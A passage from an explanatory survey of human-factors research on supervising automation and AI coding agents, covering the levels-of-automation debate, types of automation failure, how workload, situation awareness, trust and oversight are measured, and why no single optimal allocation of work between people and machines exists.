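Endsley also defended the model as a claim about probabilities. On her reading, more automation makes a bad recovery more likely but does not guarantee one, so a few experiments that fail to find the effect cannot refute it. She cited 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation, with experienced crews in real aircraft, and classed 58% of them as cases of lost awareness or of pilots being out of the loop.

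But a list of flights that went wrong cannot show how often crews recovered, or whether they would have recovered more often with less automation. Jamieson and Skraaning also objected that the published model makes its predictions for all conditions. Its defenders can restrict it to certain conditions, but they have to say which ones beforehand.

### What counts as a failure

Wickens and colleagues' most interesting objection was that the model is about what happens when the automated aid breaks down or gives bad advice. In the simulator experiment, the aid worked and a valve in the plant got stuck. An aid that helps people manage faults might well improve their response if the aid itself does not fail.

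Endsley, who agreed with most of the other objections, rejected this one. She thought the stuck valve was typical of real automation failures. When the valve stuck, the computerised procedure could not go on to its next step, so the operators lost its help even though nothing was wrong with its software.

Skraaning and Jamieson then argued, in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), that researchers had never properly defined the term. A narrow definition leaves out many real accidents, while a definition that includes any unexpected behaviour covers almost everything. They distinguished three kinds of failure caused by automation:

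- **Elementary failures** are breakdowns inside the automation, such as a programming error or a loss of power.
- **Systemic failures** happen when the automation depends on something else that goes wrong. In 2009, a faulty altimeter led the automatic throttle of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 to cut engine power during the approach to landing.
- **Interaction breakdowns** come from a mismatch between the design and the people who use it, such as a hidden change of mode. In 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 did not realise that the automatic throttle was no longer holding their speed.

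They put people's slips and misconceptions, including those that come from poor training, in a separate category.

All three kinds could affect the developer. Her agent could crash, which she would notice. It could install a bad fix because the tests passed on a server running an old version of the code. Or an update could switch it from proposing changes to making them, without her realising. Someone who recovers easily from a crash might not notice a bad fix for days, so she would learn little about that risk from an experiment that only simulates crashes.

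Existing experiments cover these kinds of failure unevenly. When two other researchers applied the scheme to 93 cases from driving research, they classed 82 as interaction breakdowns and found only two studies that used systemic failures. The boundaries between the kinds are also blurred. Loft asked how an aid that gives bad advice because of faulty programming (an elementary failure) differs from one that misleads its user because it is unreliable (an interaction breakdown). In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) proposed a complementary classification based on skilled, rule-following and knowledge-based behaviour. Endsley said that nobody had shown that people respond differently to the different kinds of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson agreed that this still needed testing and said they had begun to study systemic failures in the nuclear simulator.

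How often the automation fails also affects how people perform. Most experiments, including the one with the nuclear crews, put several failures in one session. Loft pointed out that people often miss the first failure and then get better at detecting later ones, because they have learned to expect failures. At work, people increasingly supervise systems that almost never fail, so nearly every failure is a surprise.

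Good evidence is hard to collect because a participant can be surprised for the first time only once. An experiment with eight crews therefore yields only eight first failures, or about two for each of four degrees of automation. Failures in experiments are also usually random, whereas experienced operators learn which conditions make a system unreliable and can be ready for them. In practice, people may therefore handle rare failures worse and predictable failures better than they do in the usual experiment.

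### Refine the levels or give them up

David Kaber, an engineer who had developed a scale of levels of automation with Endsley in the 1990s, started a broader debate in a 2018 journal issue. He was dissatisfied with the inconsistent results of experiments on levels, and he wanted to keep the levels but describe each in much more detail. For each level of the scale for cars, for example, designers would have an account of how a driver performs, how hard she works and how much she is aware of, both in normal conditions and when something goes wrong.

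Those who replied to Kaber disagreed about whether detail was the problem. Wickens (2017) argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying the trade-off model in some ways and elaborating it in others would meet some of his concerns about its use in design. Endsley proposed a larger model in which the level of automation is one of several factors, including interface design. Cummings thought the levels were useful only for classifying systems. Neelam Naikar objected that levels describe who does a job, but a designer also needs to know who could do it if circumstances changed.

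In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) tried to use nearly all of these ideas. A designer would begin with levels and degrees of automation while the system is still a concept, use other methods to work out the details and test prototypes, and then revise the models with data from operation. This is a practical way to use rival approaches, but it does not settle which predicts best, because each has a different job and they never have to predict the same outcome.

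Jamieson and Skraaning wanted to stop using levels of automation to predict performance, and they drew on two older sources to argue for this. In 1963 Nehemiah Jordan, writing about function allocation, said that when a science stays in a dead end despite hard work, the likely cause is "faulty concepts" and not a lack of facts. In 1985 Harold Price wrote that function-allocation methods need plentiful data adjusted to the conditions of each new design, and that such data "do not now exist" and "probably never will."

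A rough count shows why Price might be right. Even a coarse scheme, with three levels of automation at each of the four stages, gives 3⁴ = 81 possible designs. Testing each design with novices and experts, in normal operation and under each of the three kinds of failure, means covering 81 × 2 × 4 = 648 combinations for one task. The next version of the software could make the results out of date.

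The lumberjack model is a way around this problem. If the outcomes always move in the same direction, researchers can test a few combinations and infer the rest. A few experiments with professionals matter so much to both sides because, if professionals do not show the pattern, researchers cannot extend results from students to power plants and have to collect the data they hoped to infer.

Kaber argued for keeping the levels of automation because they are useful and researchers have nothing better to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning disagreed that a model with poor predictions was useful, and said that critics of a theory do not have to supply a replacement. The second point is logically correct, but designers still have to choose something. Jamieson and Skraaning's own approach is to build prototypes, test them with experienced operators in realistic conditions, and draw design principles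 from the results. This gives good advice about nuclear control rooms, but it is slow and leaves open how far a principle found in one control room applies elsewhere, which is the same problem they find in the lumberjack model.

### Newer tests and AI assistants

Recent experiments have not settled whether the level of automation predicts performance. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant* compared two levels, with students working alone on a nuclear simulator. At the lower level the system acted only when the student told it to, and at the higher level it acted by itself except in certain situations. Students rated their overall workload at 22 out of 100 under the lower level and 25 under the higher one, a difference that was not significant. They felt more time pressure under the higher level (28 against 19), but they also reacted about a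 fifth faster to a second task, which suggests that they had more attention to spare.

Chinese researchers who compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures for nuclear plants found much of the predicted pattern. With more automation, operators performed better and had a lower workload, but their situation awareness fell. In driving research, Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that earlier studies disagreed about whether partial automation changes a driver's workload.

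Automation can also affect behaviour that the model leaves out. *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking* (2025) used a game in which people pump up a virtual balloon to earn more but lose the money if it bursts. The level of automation changed how far they pumped, and the analysis attributed this to a change in their sense of agency, the feeling of making things happen oneself. Through this change, higher automation led to less risk-taking. The analysis treated every balloon as a separate observation, although each person pumped many, so the estimate is less precise than it appears.

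The evidence on AI assistants mostly concerns skills. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it matters. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this applies to AI agents, citing studies that link sustained use of AI to weaker critical thinking, poorer vigilance and skill loss. They add that people who start out using agents may never develop the expertise needed to correct them.

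This argument draws on studies of AI use in general, which did not compare degrees of automation and then make the agent fail. The process it describes also takes months or years, so a single laboratory session would miss it. Kaber worries about the same process in cars. Automation that handles minor hazards deprives drivers of practice, and their ability to deal with moderate hazards may decline faster than engineers can automate the response.

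The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the 2014 findings might support valid predictions for simple work, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the model's application to complex work remains an open question. So the prediction has fair support for novices on simple tasks and remains unsettled for experts. The developer is an expert when her agent works on code she wrote, but close to a novice when it works in a programming language new to her. According to Mitchell and colleagues, even experienced developers tend to rely on AI too much when the language is new to them.

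## How workload, awareness, trust and teamwork are measured

In the argument over the lumberjack model, Wickens and his colleagues doubted that the nuclear crews' awareness had risen, because they doubted the questionnaire behind the finding. Measures of workload, trust and teamwork raise similar doubts. Researchers have several respectable ways to measure each of these, and the results often disagree, so the choice of measure can decide whether a model of supervision passes a test.

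### Mental workload

A supervisor who is using nearly all her attention has little left for unexpected events, so designers want to know how close she is to her limit. To find out, they ask her, give her an extra task, or record signals from her body.

The usual way of asking is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. It has six scales from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how badly the person thinks she did. After a morning with three agents, the developer might answer 80, 5, 60, 70, 35 and 20, which average 45. In the original version she also compares the scales two at a time and picks the one that added more to her workload. Suppose that in the 15 comparisons she picks mental demand five times, time pressure four times, effort three times, her own performance twice, frustration once and physical demand never. Her weighted score is

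(5 × 80 + 4 × 60 + 3 × 70 + 2 × 20 + 1 × 35) / 15 ≈ 62.

Researchers use both versions, so a score of 45 in one experiment and 62 in another could come from identical answers.

To measure workload with a secondary task, researchers might have a supervisor press a key whenever a tone sounds. Slower presses suggest that the agents are taking up more of her attention, and they can appear even when her main work is as good as before. Reaction time also has a true zero, so 600 milliseconds is twice 300, whereas a TLX score of 60 is not known to mean twice the workload of a score of 30.

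The bodily signals used to measure mental workload include heart rhythm, brain waves, blood flow in the brain, pupil size and nose temperature. *A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload* (Tao, Tan and colleagues, 2019) counted 78 such measures in 91 studies and found no consensus on their validity.

People who use workload measures usually assume that they all reflect one underlying quantity, in which case somebody who scores high on one should tend to score high on the others. Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload*, tested this with 150 people who operated a simulated unmanned ground vehicle. The participants watched for threats, scene changes, or both at once, while the researchers recorded brain waves, heart activity, blood flow, blood oxygen in the frontal cortex, eye movements and questionnaire answers. The individual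 measures were reliable, and several distinguished the easier scenarios from the harder ones, but the researchers found no general workload factor common to them.

The two results are compatible. Suppose two developers each go from supervising one agent to three. Both report more workload and both show a change in heart rhythm, so both measures detect the harder job. But the developer who reports more strain may be the one whose heart rhythm changes less. A designer could therefore use either measure to find out which job is harder, but a manager trying to identify which developer is about to be overwhelmed could get different answers from the two.

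Measures also sometimes disagree about which task is hardest. In a simulated nuclear control room, 81 people checked whether controls were set correctly, watched gauges for changes, and operated the controls. Watching the gauges was the hardest task according to the questionnaire and frontal blood oxygen, but the easiest according to brain waves. Heart activity and blood flow suggested that checking the controls was the hardest. A designer who wanted to automate the most demanding task could have justified choosing either watching the gauges or checking the controls, depending on the measure.

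In a similar comparison, *Measuring and reducing surgical staff stress in a realistic operating room setting* reports 24 correlations between staff members' own workload ratings and the electrical activity of their skin, a sign of arousal. They ranged from −0.06 to 0.35, and none was statistically significant.

TLX scores are also only weakly related to performance. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) lists ten performance scores from experiments on demanding tasks, with between 101 and 342 participants each. A higher overall TLX score went with significantly worse performance on only four of them. The strongest of those four correlations, −0.35, accounts for about 12% of the variance in performance.

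Individual scales tracked performance better than the overall score did. People's ratings of how badly they had done matched their results on seven of the ten tasks. On the three vigilance tasks, people who reported more effort performed better. The overall score adds effort to self-rated failure, so on those tasks it combined a rating that rose with performance and one that fell with it.

Matthews and his co-authors accept that workload questionnaires still help designers detect dangerous levels of demand and compare interfaces, and that agreement may be better when researchers follow the same person over time. They think poor measurement explains only some of the disagreement. They suggest that researchers either split workload into several distinct quantities and study each, or stop asking what a measure represents and keep it if it predicts something that matters, such as errors.

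A formula built the second way may not work for other tasks. In the ground-vehicle experiment, seven measures together explained 40% of the differences in how accurately people spotted changes on a map. The same people also looked for threatening figures in a video feed in the same simulator, and none of the bodily signals correlated with their accuracy on that task. A general model of supervision would have to work across tasks that differ much more than these two, which shared a screen.

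### Situation awareness

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 earlier reviews covering at least 477 studies and found 38 tools for measuring a person's awareness of a situation. The two best known quiz the person about it.

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze a simulation at unpredictable moments, hide the displays and ask the developer questions, such as which agent is waiting for an answer, what it is stuck on and which agent will finish next. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the developer keeps working with the displays in view. Researchers ask one question at a time, let her put it off until she is ready, and record how long she takes and whether she is right.

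SAGAT measures what a person has in her memory, while SPAM measures what she can find out in time, so they can give conflicting results. A developer who keeps a status dashboard open may stop memorising which agent is doing what, because she can look it up in a second. She will do badly on SAGAT but answer quickly and correctly on SPAM. A researcher could therefore conclude that the dashboard has damaged her awareness or helped it, depending on the method.

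Moens and colleagues recommend SAGAT as current best practice, relying heavily on analyses by Endsley, who developed it. She counted how often each method detected a difference in awareness that researchers had expected to find. SAGAT did so in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 that applied it as intended, compared with 64% for SPAM. This is good evidence if the expectations were right. But the dispute over the nuclear crews was about whether the expected difference existed, and choosing a method because it usually finds such differences cannot settle that.

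Each method also has practical drawbacks. Researchers can't freeze a real aircraft to ask questions, and some reviewers worry that the interruptions change the awareness being measured, although none of the 11 studies that looked for harm to performance or workload found any. Six of 15 SPAM studies did find such harm. People can also postpone SPAM's questions until they are less busy, so researchers may learn least about the moments when awareness matters most.

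Asking people to rate their own awareness is easier, but most studies found no significant correlation between these ratings and scores on either quiz. Endsley attributes this to the ratings reflecting confidence and workload. Eye tracking can show that the developer looked at a warning, but not that she understood it.

Some researchers reject the idea that awareness is something inside one person. *Is situation awareness all in the mind?*, by Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, compares three views. Psychologists place awareness in people's minds, engineers place it in the displays and objects that people use, and specialists in systems ergonomics place it in the interaction between the two. Stanton and his colleagues favour the last view because they think it explains the most about how people work with technology. On this view, hiding the developer's dashboard removes part of what researchers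 are trying to measure. Researchers who take this view also don't have to find out what is in someone else's head.

If a person and a computer together count as aware whenever the information is somewhere in the system, their awareness can be excellent while nobody knows what happened. For example, an agent's log may record that it deleted a database table, but the developer may not read the log for a week. A defender of this definition could count only information that reaches somebody in time to act, but researchers would then still have to find out what people know.

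Whichever view is right, awareness measures are related to task performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pooled 87 studies and found a moderate positive association, but an association of that size is not enough for the developer to decide whether to keep her dashboard.

### Trust

Trust is a person's belief that a system will do what she needs without her checking. Reliance is the behavior of letting the system act or accepting its work. Researchers measure trust with rating scales and reliance by observation, and sometimes use observed reliance as a stand-in for trust.

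*Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* describes an experiment that recorded both players' trust ratings and their behaviour. In a game about defending cities from missiles, each player shared control of the crosshair with a software agent. After each round, players rated the statement "I can trust the agent" from 1 to 11. The researchers also logged how long the player and the agent each controlled the crosshair. The two measures may not match. A player could give the agent a 10 and still keep the crosshair for most of the round because she is the better shot or enjoys shooting.

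Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One said they would not directly use the AI's output on a high-priority task, but accepted it more readily when little was at stake. Their opinion of the tool need not have changed between the two. The interviews show that reliance depends on more than trust, but they did not include a trust scale, so they cannot show how large the gap between trust and reliance was.

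People can also rely on a system without much reason to trust it. In the experiment that followed the interviews, one participant accepted the AI's code because rewriting it would have taken too long. Another accepted code without understanding all of it. Anyone looking only at the acceptance logs could have counted both as trusting users.

What a designer should fix depends on why a developer supervising an AI agent relies on it so little. If she relies too little on a good agent because she distrusts it, a record of its past successes may help. If she checks every line because the software handles payments, that record may change nothing, and her checking may be sensible.

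### Team performance

Researchers who want to score person and machine together have even more measures to choose from. Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2018), in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, considered 188 articles and found no agreed set of benchmark measures. They reduced more than 100 candidates to ten:

- for the person: judgment, allocation of attention, mental computation, and errors about which mode the machine is in;
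- for the machine: how much of the person's attention it demands, what state it is in, and how often it makes errors;
- for the team: productive time, cohesion, and interventions by the person.

Some of these choices are hard to defend. Damacharla and colleagues left out trust, cognitive load and fatigue because they saw no concrete objective way to measure them. But they kept "mental computation", which they discuss together with mental workload and cognitive load. They also kept cohesion, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire in human teams and have no standard way to measure in teams that include a machine.

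Productive time is the time the machine runs by itself plus the time the person spends on manual work, planned or unplanned. An afternoon the developer spends repairing a bad fix therefore counts as productive.

Damacharla and colleagues suggest that performance is best at some middle number of interventions, because mistakes recur when there are too few and the work keeps stopping when there are too many. A designer who counts 12 interventions an hour therefore cannot tell whether 12 is good unless she already knows the best number, which is roughly what she wanted the measure to help her find.

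A single term can cover several measures. Neglect tolerance is how long a system keeps working acceptably after its supervisor stops attending to it. Damacharla and colleagues found that researchers had also used it to mean the machine's idle time, the time it needs to catch up, or the time it operates without anyone intervening. An agent that runs alone for 20 minutes but stops working acceptably after 5 has a neglect tolerance of 5 minutes by the first definition and 20 by the last.

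Later reviewers found many experiments but the same lack of common terms. Schelble, Barron and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, collected 76 empirical articles, most of which varied factors such as the agent's characteristics, the team's make-up, training or communication. They judged some findings clear and consistent, but wanted more research on the mechanisms that link a team's inputs to its outcomes. Thomas O'Neill, a psychologist who worked on that review, writes in *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research* that the field has no common criteria for what counts as a human-autonomy team. Two reviews of human-autonomy teams could therefore include different kinds of experiments.

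Studies of AI supervision have the same problem. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most of this work is either conceptual or uses controlled experiments with artificial checking tasks and proxy measures, which are easy to record and stand in for the quantity of interest. It is hard to know how well a proxy reflects that quantity.

### Three measures of the same 71 tasks

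Dissanayake and colleagues tested this directly by measuring oversight in three ways in one experiment. Their definitions were:

- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work. Participants rated their confidence and their thoroughness from 1 to 5.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what people visibly do to check it, such as reading the code, going back to the requirements, running tests or questioning the agent.
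- **Effective oversight** is whether they find and fix a defect that the researchers planted.

The 36 participants all knew at least basic Python, and most described themselves as intermediate programmers. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct solution, one with an obvious defect that failed a set of automatic checks, and one with a silent defect that passed them. The researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

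In the Billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Somebody who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen a nonzero total. In Conflicts, which combined overlapping class times, the code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so it merged a class that ended at ten with one that began at ten.

Participants did some checking beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable outcome (92%). Their average confidence was 4.13 out of 5, but they fixed the defect in only 28 of the 71 tasks (39%). Somebody measuring behaviour or confidence would conclude that people supervised the agent well, while somebody measuring results would conclude that they mostly failed.

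| Task | Participants who fixed the silent defect | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Equipment | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Waitlist | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Billing | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Nine times as many people fixed the Billing defect as the Conflicts defect, but average confidence varied by at most 0.67 points. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained. Seeing their results after the first round did not make their confidence more accurate in the second.

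The researchers traced where the checking went wrong. In 23 tasks, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 tasks they tested something that the requirements made risky, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. They misread that evidence in five of the 35, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. They repaired the defect in the remaining 26, and made two other repairs by different routes.

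Thoroughness ratings were more informative than confidence ratings, but only when comparing ratings from the same person. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the one they caught. Between people, a higher rating did not mean more checking. A developer who gives a 4 may have checked less than one who gives a 3, so a manager cannot use the ratings to compare developers.

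Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they solved and 5.8 on those they missed. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing on the tasks they solved (62% against 43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking, so software that treated keystrokes as a sign of attention could have rated the more careful participants as less attentive. Eye movements did not reliably indicate success. Across all the tasks, people who caught the defect fixed their gaze on fewer points per minute, but the 16 participants with one success and one failure fixed on more points per minute when they succeeded. Heart and breathing measures did not distinguish success from failure.

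Studies of inspection work with robots also need to measure searching separately from noticing, because an inspector can uncover a whole board without noticing what is on it. In *Lean back or lean in?*, participants used a computer mouse to uncover images of boards and look for defects. The researchers recorded the area uncovered and the time spent separately from the number of defects found in the five trials where the robot had missed one.

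Effective oversight seems the most natural of the three measures to prefer because it comes closest to what a supervisor is for, but its catch rate depended heavily on which defects the researchers had planted. The 39% figure therefore reflects these six defects as much as the participants. The rate also rose from 10 of 36 tasks in the first round to 18 of 35 in the second, after participants had seen their results and, as one put it, suspected "a trap". Researchers can calculate a catch rate only when they know which defects were there to catch. In the developer's real project, nobody has planted or counted the defects, so she has only confidence and activity, the two measures that looked good when supervision was failing.

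The experiment used short tasks, and its 36 participants were between 19 and 35 years old. Professional developers might do better, since advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, but there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no difference. The gap between confidence and detection is harder to attribute to the sample, because it appeared across tasks and in both rounds.

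### Opposite verdicts, and whether more measures would help

Suppose two research teams evaluate the same new feature, a short AI-written summary of what each coding agent has done. One team asks developers how confident they are in their reviews, finds that confidence has risen, and reports that summaries improve oversight. The other plants defects, finds that developers catch fewer of them, and reports that summaries make oversight worse. Both teams may have done careful work, and both findings can be true because they measure different things. A reader who compares only the conclusions will think the evidence conflicts, and may look for the explanation in the participants or the software. Averaging the results would not help, because the average would depend on how many teams had chosen each measure.

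The obvious remedy is to use several measures in every study, as *Teammates Instead of Tools* does. Each participant monitored four software agents that looked for targets, under four levels of autonomy. These ranged from manual control to a level at which the agent acted and the person could change its decision afterwards. The study evaluated coordination, mission performance, team effectiveness, trust, stress, workload and decision-making.

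A profile like this prevents the confusion between the two teams in the example, since each would have seen the other's result. It also helps designers repair a system, because it distinguishes between problems that a single score would combine. If developers in the coding experiment never tested the risky requirement, a tool could point out untested requirements, but if they tested it and misread the output, they would need help interpreting it.

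But like the separate ranks for each stage of a task, a profile puts two designs in order only if one is better on everything, and that becomes rarer as the number of measures grows. If seven measures were unrelated, the chance that one of two designs would beat the other on all seven would be 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 64. Real measures are often related, so clear winners should be more common than that. If the measures always gave the same ranking, though, one would be enough. Researchers add a measure because it might show something new, and any new result can contradict a ranking that the other measures supported.

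Researchers can force a ranking by combining the measures into one score, and Damacharla and colleagues expect benchmarks to work this way. They describe the score as a weighted combination specific to each application, so a team with a drone and a team with a healthcare assistant would have different scoring rules. Experiments on workload or awareness cannot supply the weights, just as no prediction could show the developer how many finished tickets would offset a missed defect.

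## What "optimal" could mean

A combined score ranks arrangements only after somebody has chosen the weights. If there were one set of weights that every supervisor ought to use, "optimal" would mean the same thing in a cockpit, a control room and a developer's office. The argument that no such universal criterion exists runs as follows:

1. Supervision serves several aims.
2. These aims conflict, so an arrangement can be better for one and worse for another.
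3. Nobody has an agreed rate of exchange between them, such as how many minutes of a supervisor's time it is worth spending to prevent one serious error.
4. Therefore no single ranking of arrangements holds for everyone.

The argument does not cover every comparison, because nobody needs weights to choose an arrangement that is better for every aim.

### Several aims, and stand-ins for them

Supervision has several aims. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take reducing risk as the main one, but they accept that others could replace it, including accuracy, human autonomy, accountability and legal liability. They see no obvious conflict between these aims and their own proposal, but one of their examples suggests that there can be one. Requiring a supervisor to file a report each time she overrides a system makes her more accountable,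 but it can also make the system less safe, because she may leave a wrong decision alone if she doubts that she can justify the change.

Each traditional method of function allocation has a built-in aim. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes three, following the engineer William Rouse's classification. Comparison allocation gives each job to whichever does it better, person or machine. Leftover allocation automates everything engineers can automate and leaves the rest to people. Economic allocation gives a job to a person if that costs less than automating it.

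Suppose the developer sorts incoming bug reports correctly 95% of the time and an agent does so 85% of the time. Comparison allocation gives the sorting to her, and leftover allocation gives it to the agent. Economic allocation gives it to whichever is cheaper, which may change with the agent's price. Inagaki objects that the leftover and economic methods ignore the people who will do the work and may leave them unsure what they are responsible for. They also may not like the resulting job. Job satisfaction is a further aim, which none of the three methods addresses directly.

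Researchers seldom measure the aims themselves. In the 1951 report that contains the Fitts list, Paul Fitts and nine co-authors wrote that safety and efficiency are the ultimate criteria for a system, but that a researcher "usually cannot deal directly with ultimate criteria" and has to find intermediate measures for the system's parts. Mid-air collisions, for example, are too rare to count in an experiment, so a researcher might count late radio messages instead. Another researcher, equally concerned with safety, might count the aircraft that a controller loses track of. If a new display reduces late messages but causes controllers to lose track of more aircraft, the two researchers will disagree about whether it is better, even though they have the same aim.

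### What each design gives up

The Defense Science Board, which advised the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy, also identified five trade-offs that designers make, knowingly or not, when they add autonomy to a system. The last column of the table translates each into an example with coding agents.

| Trade-off | What can go wrong | With coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality or resilience | The system does well in expected situations and fails in surprising ones | An agent tuned to one database breaks things when the team changes to another |
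| Efficiency or thoroughness | The system keeps to a plan after the situation has changed | An agent finishes a feature that a colleague has already replaced |
| Centralised or distributed control | Coordination takes up people's time | The developer has to settle which agent may edit a shared file |
| Local or global view | Too much data slows down decisions | She studies one agent's log and misses a clash between the other two |
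| Short-term or long-term goals | Collaboration breaks down | Skipping reviews meets today's deadline, and soon nobody understands the code |

The Board's examples come from drones. Planners had expected to need 20 continuous reconnaissance patrols, but commanders came to want 85, more than the system was designed to handle. It was not unusual for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol. The Predator drone collected so much data that the military needed 30% more analysts to sort it, while only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot.

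The Board asked designers to make these trade-offs openly but did not specify the right balance. Designers could not have calculated it for the first trade-off, because the Board was still calling for a formal measure of brittleness, the tendency to fail outside expected conditions.

Two aims may seem to conflict only because nobody has built a design that serves both. The Board estimated that automatic take-off and landing could cut the Predator's operating costs by 30%, and it considered this a proven technology that the military was not using enough.

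Other conflicts are provable. An AI adviser may be expected both to agree with its user when she wants agreement and to be right when she needs help. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) proves that a single model cannot do both as well as possible if the best model for each purpose is different and the user sometimes makes mistakes. It proposes using more than one model, which removes this conflict but makes the system more complicated.

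### Two designs for a hundred tasks

Knowing that aims conflict does not settle how much of one to give up for another. Suppose the developer hands her agents 100 tasks and has two designs for supervising them (the figures are invented). In design A, she looks only at the tasks where an agent reports a problem. She spends 10 minutes, and there are 4 errors, one of them grave, such as charging customers twice. In design B, she does the riskiest steps herself and approves the others. She spends 60 minutes, and there are 6 errors because she makes slips that the agents would not, but none is grave.

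Somebody who counts errors will choose A, and somebody who counts only grave errors will choose B. To combine the two, let an ordinary error cost 1, a grave error *G*, and a minute of attention *m*. Design A then costs 3 + *G* + 10*m* and design B costs 6 + 60*m*, so B is better when

3 + *G* + 10*m* > 6 + 60*m*, that is, when *G* > 3 + 50*m*.

If an ordinary error takes ten minutes to repair, a minute is worth a tenth of an error (*m* = 0.1), and B is better if a grave error is more than 8 times as bad as an ordinary one. If the developer is busier and *m* is 0.5, the threshold rises to 28. Someone who puts *G* at 20 should therefore choose B in a quiet week and A just before a deadline, even though the agents and their error rates are the same.

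She can estimate *m* by timing her repairs. *G* is harder to estimate because the losses fall on different people: she loses time, her customers lose money, and her employer loses customers. An experiment could measure each loss but could not determine how many minutes of her time a customer's loss is worth.

People can prefer the same design without agreeing on the exact value of *G*. At *m* = 0.1, an employer who puts *G* at 20 and a customer who puts it at 500 both prefer B. They would prefer different designs only if their values fell on opposite sides of 8. So the argument against a universal criterion shows only that there is no complete ranking of designs without an agreed rate of exchange. People can still agree about many pairs.

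### Is expected utility already universal?

An economist might object that expected utility theory already provides a universal criterion. Under this theory, a decision maker gives each possible outcome a number for how much she values it, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if she did this. On this view, the developer and the operator of a nuclear plant already share a criterion and differ only in the weights they use.

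Under expected utility, whether design A or design B is optimal depends on *G* and *m*, so two people can apply it correctly and choose differently. Engineers can calculate an optimal amount of supervision for a given objective, but someone has to supply that objective.

The form is still useful because it exposes inconsistent choices. A team that picks design A when *m* is 0.1 has in effect judged a grave error to be at most 8 times as bad as an ordinary one. If it then spends 100 minutes, worth 10 ordinary errors, on preventing one equally grave error in the same software, it is valuing the two grave errors differently and ought to have a reason.

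Choosing the weights is harder when a group has to decide. A single supervisor can ask herself what she would give up to avoid a grave error. *Function allocation in complex systems* argues for involving everyone with a stake, including those who commission, sponsor, design and use a system. That is a good way to find out what people value, but expected utility theory does not specify how to combine the weights they give to different outcomes.

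Voting doesn't fully solve this either. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions unless one person's ranking always decides. A group can still choose a design by bargaining or voting, but its choice will depend partly on the procedure.

### The 1997 debate

At the 1997 annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, Thomas Sheridan chaired a debate on the proposition that "allocating functions between humans and machines can never be done on a rational basis". According to *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998), Harold Van Cott and Richard Pew argued for the proposition, and David Woods and Peter Hancock argued against it. The invited commentators were Harold Price, who had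 doubted that designers would ever have the data they need, and Alphonse Chapanis, who co-wrote the 1951 report.

Woods's side in the debate is surprising, because five years later he and Dekker urged designers to stop asking which tasks should go to people and which to machines. But he could reject that question and still think designers can have good reasons for choosing a system. He also may not have chosen which side to argue.

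Whether it is true that the choice between designs A and B can never be rational depends on what "rational" means. If a rational choice is one that follows from stated aims and evidence, the choice can be rational, and "never" is too strong. If a rational choice is one that every competent designer would make, the claim is true wherever people's weights differ enough to reverse the ranking.

Even the more modest kind of rationality requires numbers that designers often lacked. Shortly after the debate, *The NATO Defence Research Group Workshop on Function Allocation* (Beevis and Essens, 1997) described a NATO research group's review of the human-engineering techniques used in different countries. The review found that function allocation techniques were the weakest class, and a later workshop concluded that the approach had not changed significantly in three decades. Most techniques recorded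 only whether the person or the machine was better at a function, not how much better, which designers need to know to compare two designs. Designers could therefore seldom relate the results to the performance of the whole system. In 2014, more than 60 years after people had recognised the problem, Cummings still saw little progress on allocating roles.

Sheridan asked in the subtitle of *Function allocation* (2000) whether the activity was "algorithm, alchemy or apostasy". He complained that many engineers had treated the Fitts list as gospel, though it was never meant to be. Inagaki quotes a later book in which Sheridan says that the data needed to use the list depend on context and are mostly unavailable. He proposes there to stop comparing people with machines but keep the idea that they complement each other.

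### Better than the person, or better than both?

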